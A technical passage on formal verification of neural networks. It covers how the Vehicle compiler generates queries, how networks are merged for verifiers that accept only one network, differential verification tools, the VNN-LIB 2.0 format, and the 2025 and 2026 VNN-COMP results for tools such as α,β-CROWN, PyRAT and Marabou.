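The measured version of Vehicle seems to have written a separate query for each combination of alternatives in a counterexample, which would explain the figure of 42 queries. Property 8 of ACAS Xu, for example, requires that one of two advisories gets the best score. In a counterexample, each of the two must lose to one of its four rivals, which gives 4 · 4 = 16 combinations. The counts for all ten properties are 1, 1, 1, 1, 4, 8, 2, 16, 4 and 4, which add up to 42. Under the appendix's rule for joining alternatives with `or`, ten queries would have been enough. The manual's warning about an "and" under a "for all" also fits this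 explanation. If so, the encoder–decoder property would still produce 1,568 queries in practice.

These times cover only compilation. Solving a query can take hours or days, according to the manual, and the paper reports no solving times. Of the three specifications, only monotonicity has more than one network application left after merging, and both applications are of the same network. None of the three uses two different networks or nests one network application inside another, although the paper's introduction motivates the algorithm with encoder–decoder models. The stop-sign rule should compile about as fast as monotonicity, since both need one substitution for each whole tensor and a list of element-wise assertions, but the published measurements don't include such a property.

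### The argument for correctness

A compiler error could cause a false property to be reported as proved. Daggitt and colleagues argue informally that the algorithm is correct. Most steps rewrite a small part of the formula and can be checked one at a time. The exception is the treatment of network calls, where the compiler records an equation in one place and adds it to the formula in another. They argue that this is safe because each equation constrains only a fresh input variable, which can take the value of the call's argument whatever values the user variables take. The added equation therefore never rules out a solution.

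They also claim that the algorithm is correct for any type of number, including floating-point numbers, provided that the equation solver is. This condition is strict, because a solver that is correct for floating-point numbers would have to reject the paper's own opening example. With a = (10⁸, 1) and 32-bit floating-point numbers, both a₀ + a₁ and a₀ − a₁ round to 10⁸, so the network receives x = (10⁸, 10⁸). The rearranged formula a₁ = 0.5(x₀ − x₁) then gives 0, and the query excludes this input because it requires a₁ > 0. If f is positive there, the query misses a valid solution.

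NaN causes a problem that no equation solver can fix. The compiler turns "not y > 0" into y ≤ 0, so its queries miss a controller that returns NaN, just as the hand-written query did. The argument about fresh variables also fails because an equation with a NaN argument has no solution.

Neither problem arises over the real numbers, and Vehicle's specifications use the type `Real`. The informal argument is convincing for these specifications, subject to the usual caveat about rounding in the deployed network. A formal proof would have to define the meaning of both languages relative to a network theory and show that compilation preserves it. Daggitt and colleagues leave this to future work, but add that such a proof would allow the certificates that some verifiers produce for single queries to be extended to whole specifications.

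## What verifiers accept, and how networks are merged when they accept only one

A compiler such as Vehicle can generate a query about both a detector and a controller, but many verifiers load only one ONNX file. To use such a verifier, someone first has to merge the two networks and rewrite the query for the merged network.

### Merging the running example

For "if g fires, f brakes", this takes four steps:

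1. Rename the internal tensors so that no name occurs in both networks. Exported files often use the same names, such as `weight_1`, and a clash could make the detector run on the controller's weights.
2. Create a single input x with two pixels and connect it to the first operation of each network.
3. Join the two outputs into one vector, with the controller's output in position 0 and the detector's in position 1.
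4. Rewrite the property in terms of these positions.

With the first controller, the merged network computes

F(x) = (x₁ − 0.2, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1))

and the property fits into a version 1.0 query. Its first lines declare the inputs `X_0` and `X_1` and the outputs `Y_0` and `Y_1`, in the same way as the earlier version 1.0 query, and its assertions are:

```
(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1.0))
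(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
(assert (> Y_1 0.0))
```

At (0.1, 1) the merged network returns (−0.1, 0.1), so the query is satisfiable and the property fails, as before. The equalities between u and v are no longer needed, because the merged network feeds the same image to both branches. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that removes 150,528 assertions.

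Not every verifier can read the strict inequality in the last line. Ladner and colleagues report that Agate, a new verifier in the 2026 competition, could not when its developer submitted it. Replacing `>` with `>=` doesn't work, because the detector's output is never negative. `Y_1 >= 0` would always be true, and the safe second controller would fail on a black image. A small margin, such as `Y_1 >= 0.001`, avoids this, but the proof then doesn't cover images on which the detector fires with an output below 0.001.

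The verifier also has to handle a network with branches. The team behind nnenum, another competitor, reports only "some support" for residual connections, which skip some layers and rejoin the network later. If a verifier accepts only a plain sequence of layers, the user can put the two networks side by side in each layer. In the running example, a hidden layer computes max(0, x₁) and max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and an output layer subtracts 0.2 from the first number. The ReLU added to x₁ changes nothing because x₁ is never negative. In larger networks, each merged weight matrix after the first has one network's weights in its top left corner, the other's in its bottom right corner, and zeros elsewhere. Two 100 by 100 matrices become one 200 by 200 matrix, and half of its 40,000 entries are zero.

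*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a merged network to compare a whole model with a circuit, a part of the model that is supposed to do the same job. The method removes pieces of the model one at a time and verifies after each removal that the correct class's score has changed by at most δ. For ten classes, the merged network returns 20 scores, and the requirement for class k is |Yₖ − Yₖ₊₁₀| ≤ δ.

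It is unclear whether version 1.0 can express this difference. Ladner and colleagues say it lacks linear arithmetic constraints, but Roy and colleagues say it has the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0. A user can avoid the question by adding a final layer that computes Yₖ − Yₖ₊₁₀, so the query only has to bound one number.

### Separate inputs and chained networks

For monotonicity, the two copies of h need different inputs. The merged network takes a vector of six numbers, passes the first three to one copy and the last three to the other, and returns both outputs. The query then requires X_0 ≤ X_3, X_1 ≤ X_4, X_2 ≤ X_5 and Y_0 > Y_1.

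Some verifiers accept only a fixed range for each input, so they cannot take a condition such as X_0 ≤ X_3. NNV, a verifier written in MATLAB, has a function that reads a VNN-LIB file and returns lists of lower and upper bounds and the output constraints, as described in its manual page *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*. One solution is to compute the second input inside the merged network from the first input and a vector of increases, as Boetius and Leue do. Another is to return the differences X_3 − X_0, X_4 − X_1 and X_5 − X_2 as extra outputs and require them to be at least 0. The second solution is easier to build but harder to verify, because the verifier starts from a box that includes input pairs violating these conditions and can exclude them only at the output.

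Conversions between input formats become layers too. For the detector that expects pixels from −1 to 1, the merged network computes 2x − 1 at the start of the detector's branch. For a detector that works at half the resolution, the merged network averages each block of four pixels. An ONNX operation can also convert 16-bit numbers to 32 bits, so a merged file can connect two networks that a floating-point query in VNN-LIB 2.0 can't compare.

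When one network feeds another, the user merges them by connecting the output of the first to the input of the second. In the cGAN benchmark, for example, the image that passes from the generator to the discriminator becomes an internal tensor. Merging avoids a difficulty with separate declarations, where the value given for the second network's input has to equal the first network's output exactly. But a version 1.0 query can refer only to inputs and outputs, so if the property mentions the image, the merged network must also output it.

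The encoder–decoder property compares the original image x with its reconstruction, so the merged file keeps an unchanged copy of x alongside the two networks. It subtracts x from `decode (encode x)` and returns the 784 differences. The property holds if each difference is between −ε and ε for every valid image.

### What merging costs

Roy and colleagues object to merging for two reasons. First, the verifier checks a file that nobody deploys. If the person who wrote the merging script swapped the two outputs or rescaled the wrong branch, the proof is valid for the merged network but can't be relied on for the car. Running all three files on the same images and comparing the outputs will expose such gross errors, but it can't show that the files agree on every image.

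Merging also weakens later checks. Retraining the detector normally makes Vehicle's hash check fail. But if the user gave Vehicle a merged file, retraining leaves that file unchanged, so the stored result still passes the check until somebody repeats the merge.

The other objection is that a verifier can't share bounds between copies of the same network. For two copies with the same range of inputs, sharing saves at most half the work of computing the bounds. A verifier can gain much more by pairing the neurons of the two copies, which is hard to do once merging has obscured where each copy came from.

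Two copies of the detector show the difference. Both receive the same image, so both compute the sum s = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the verifier uses zonotopes, sets described by a centre plus error terms that each range from −1 to 1. A zonotope can't follow the bend in a ReLU exactly, so the verifier replaces max(0, s) with

0.5s + 0.25 + 0.25e

where e is a new error term. For every s between −1 and 1, some value of e gives the true output. How far apart can the outputs of the two copies be?

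- If the verifier analyses the copies separately, each output lies between 0 and 1, so they may differ by up to 1.
- In a merged network the part 0.5s is common to both copies and cancels. Each copy has its own error term, however, so 0.25(e₁ − e₂) remains, which can reach 0.5.
- If the verifier pairs the neurons, it can bound the difference directly. The two sums are equal, and a ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by 0.

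*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) gives a similar example, in which tracking the difference between two copies of a network proves them equal, while ordinary zonotopes accumulate errors from layer to layer.

The loss of precision does not necessarily lead to a wrong answer. A verifier can treat s ≤ 0 and s > 0 as separate cases, and in each case it finds a difference of exactly 0. But a large network has too many ReLUs to split every one into cases, so the verifier may run out of time on a merged file where a method that pairs neurons would have finished immediately.

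Merging is a reasonable choice for the stop-sign rule. The detector and the controller have no weights in common, so there are no bounds to share. The only remaining problem is that the merged file differs from the deployed files, and the manufacturer can avoid this by installing the merged file in the car. Merging is much harder to justify when checking the equivalence of two nearly identical networks, because the answer depends on small differences. It is also hard to justify for a reference detector that a regulator has approved, because the approval applies to the original file.

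### Tools built to compare two networks

Some verifiers are designed to compare two networks neuron by neuron. ReluDiff, published by Paulsen, Wang and Wang in 2020, takes a range of inputs, a tolerance, and two networks with the same layers but different weights. It computes bounds on the difference between corresponding neurons, layer by layer, and tries to prove that the outputs never differ by more than the tolerance. This approach is called differential verification. NeuroDiff, from the same year, uses a finer approximation of the differences.

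Later work has extended both the method and the range of properties. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), Teuber and colleagues introduced a version for proving that two networks are equivalent, which uses one zonotope for each network and a third for the difference between them. The 2026 paper applies such zonotopes to global robustness, where the two networks are copies and their inputs are close but not equal. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), which cites ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and the zonotope work, uses branch and bound, a method that splits a problem into smaller cases when the first bounds are too loose.

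With a tool like ReluDiff, the user chooses the networks, the input range and the tolerance, but the property itself is built into the program, so the user cannot write "if g fires, f brakes". Supporting such properties would not bring much benefit, because a detector and a controller generally have no corresponding neurons whose differences stay small. General verifiers could apply the methods of these tools to networks that a VNN-LIB 2.0 query links with `isomorphic-to`, and users could still write their own assertions.

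### Reading the format without solving the query

A verifier can parse VNN-LIB 2.0 and still reject every multi-network property. In his release announcement, Daggitt listed three steps for upgrading a verifier: add one of the new parsing libraries, update the code that processes the property, and support the new command line. None of these steps adds a method for reasoning about two networks. He hoped the upgrade would be "relatively painless" and planned for a team of students to offer developers help.

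The standard lets a verifier declare, with the `supports` command, that it handles only single-network queries. Roy and colleagues explain that developers can then adopt the new format without also having to add support for multiple networks, hidden tensors or non-linear arithmetic. A verifier that supports VNN-LIB 2.0 may therefore still not accept queries about several networks.

The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* is meant to make the answers searchable. Its maintainers' software installs each registered verifier, runs the `supports` command, records the output and deletes the verifier again. A user can then filter the records from the command line:

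```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

The filter checks only the requirements that the user sets. The command above specifies polynomial arithmetic and convolutional layers but not support for multiple networks, so its results may include verifiers that handle only one. Each verifier's record is also self-reported, with no test of its accuracy.

The running example is a quick test for a verifier. The two-network query should be satisfiable for the first controller and unsatisfiable for the second. If a verifier returns a counterexample for the second controller with different values for u and v, it has ignored the assertions that make the two images equal.

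### The competition in 2025

The annual neural network verification competition shows what verifiers can do outside their developers' own examples. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams submitted tools in 2025 and one withdrew. The others competed on 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track.

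The rules defined an instance, a single task in a benchmark, as a property, a network and a time limit. A property about two networks could therefore enter only if the networks were merged into one file. The cGAN benchmark, which nnenum's team lists among its 2025 entries, was an example. Solving such an instance showed that a tool could analyse a large network with an unusual structure, but did not require it to read a query about two networks.

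### The competition in 2026

The 2026 edition was the first with VNN-LIB 2.0. Eleven teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers presented the results in Lisbon on 24 July. Ladner and colleagues report that all 24 regular benchmarks came in both versions of the format, and that tools used the version 1.0 files when they could not read a construct. Any property with a version 1.0 file fits the one-network format, so a tool could compete in the whole regular track without supporting a second network declaration or even reading version 2.0.

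Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track had no version 1.0 files to fall back on:

| Benchmark | Networks | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| `adaptive_cruise_control_non_linear_2026` | 1 | 50 |
| `smart_turn_multimodal_2026` | 1 | 50 |
| `isomorphic_acasxu_2026` | 50 | 50 |
| `monotonic_acasxu_2026` | 31 | 50 |

Judging by their names, the last two contain multi-network properties, with one comparing ACAS Xu networks that have the same structure and the other covering monotonicity of single ACAS Xu networks. Together they make up 100 of the competition's 3,618 instances. Each had a total time budget of 1.4 hours, or about 100 seconds per instance. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it, so most participants had not voted for these.

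Six tools entered both benchmarks: α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, PyRAT, SuperSimple and Vibecheck. CORA's team names the two benchmarks, and the other five teams state that they entered every benchmark. A tool that enters a benchmark may not solve it. SuperSimple, for example, is a deliberately minimal baseline that searches for a counterexample, computes one set of bounds, tightens them and returns "unknown" if that isn't enough. The organisers keep the final results in a public repository. For choosing a verifier for multi-network properties, the results on these two benchmarks are a better guide than the overall ranking.

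The scoring gives teams a reason to avoid query types that their tools don't handle well. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150 points. On a benchmark with 50 instances, a tool that gives 46 correct answers and four wrong ones scores −140, while a tool that doesn't answer scores 0.

The organisers also tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. The inputs must now satisfy the query exactly. If the outputs miss a constraint by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the organisers don't use its answer to penalise a tool that claims a proof. In the running example with the safe second controller, both networks return exactly 0 on the image (0, 1), so the detector does not fire and the image is not a counterexample. But the condition z > 0 fails by less than the tolerance, so a tool that returned this image would get full points for refuting a true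 property. A tool that proved the property would also get full points. Many detectors use a ReLU or a threshold at zero, so a user who gets a counterexample from a competition tool should check that the detector fires on it.

### Six verifiers

The table gives the evidence for six widely used verifiers. Its two rightmost columns differ because a verifier may combine several networks in its own format without reading VNN-LIB 2.0.

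| Verifier | Place in 2026 | Several networks in one query | VNN-LIB 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | entered both multi-network benchmarks | entered all benchmarks that require it |
| PyRAT | 3 | yes, according to its team | yes, according to its team |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | did not enter the multi-network benchmarks | probably not in its 2026 entry |
| NNV | 5 | manual describes one network at a time | not mentioned in the manual's page on formats |
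| CORA | 6 | entered both multi-network benchmarks | entered two of the four benchmarks that require it |
| Marabou | did not take part | yes, in its own queries | not tested in the competition |

PyRAT has the clearest claim to accepting several networks. Its team, most of whom work at the French commission that develops CAISAR, extended it for the 2026 competition to cover several inputs, several networks and more complex properties. They credit this to its "relational zonotopic domains", which track how values in different places depend on the same inputs. In the example with two detectors, this tracking makes the common part, 0.5s, cancel. PyRAT is closed-source, but researchers can get a free academic licence.

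α,β-CROWN, which won in both years, computes linear bounds for general computation graphs, including networks with branches. A merged file therefore suits it well. Its team's description for 2026 doesn't explain how it handles several declarations. It may well join the declared networks into one graph after reading them, which would spare the user the work of merging but would not by itself let the verifier pair neurons.

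CORA also uses zonotopes. It entered both ACAS Xu benchmarks but neither the cruise control benchmark nor the one with several kinds of input, which suggests that its developers added support for multiple networks before other features of version 2.0.

NeuralSAT's team entered only the regular track in both years, and the two competition reports give the same identifier for its code version. If the identifier is correct, the 2026 entry was written before VNN-LIB 2.0 was released and presumably read the version 1.0 files. But the organisers may have copied the identifier from the previous year's report by mistake.

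NNV's manual describes a workflow of loading one ONNX model, reading one property and checking the property against that model. A user who follows this workflow has to merge the networks before checking a multi-network property. NNV's developers have also written a Python successor, n2v, which did enter the multi-network benchmarks.

Agate, whose developer, David Shriver, also worked on DNNV, likewise turns a property into a network. It combines an ONNX model and its specification into a single model that expresses whether a counterexample exists, whereas DNNV splits a property into several such problems. Agate came last in 2026, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid, and it did not enter the multi-network benchmarks.

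Marabou needed changes before Xie and colleagues could use it for two networks in 2022, but Marabou 2.0 can encode several networks in a single query. In Python, a user can load the detector and the controller, set their inputs equal and add the conditions on their outputs, without creating a merged file. Marabou 2.0 also reads properties in VNN-LIB, but it dates from 2024, before VNN-LIB 2.0 existed.

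Marabou is also the only verifier that Vehicle can call directly. To use PyRAT or α,β-CROWN, a user has to export the queries with `--format VNNLibQueries`, run the verifier on each one, and work out from the individual answers whether the original property holds. Vehicle doesn't check whether a verifier supports the operations in the networks, so the user also has to check the detector and the controller separately.
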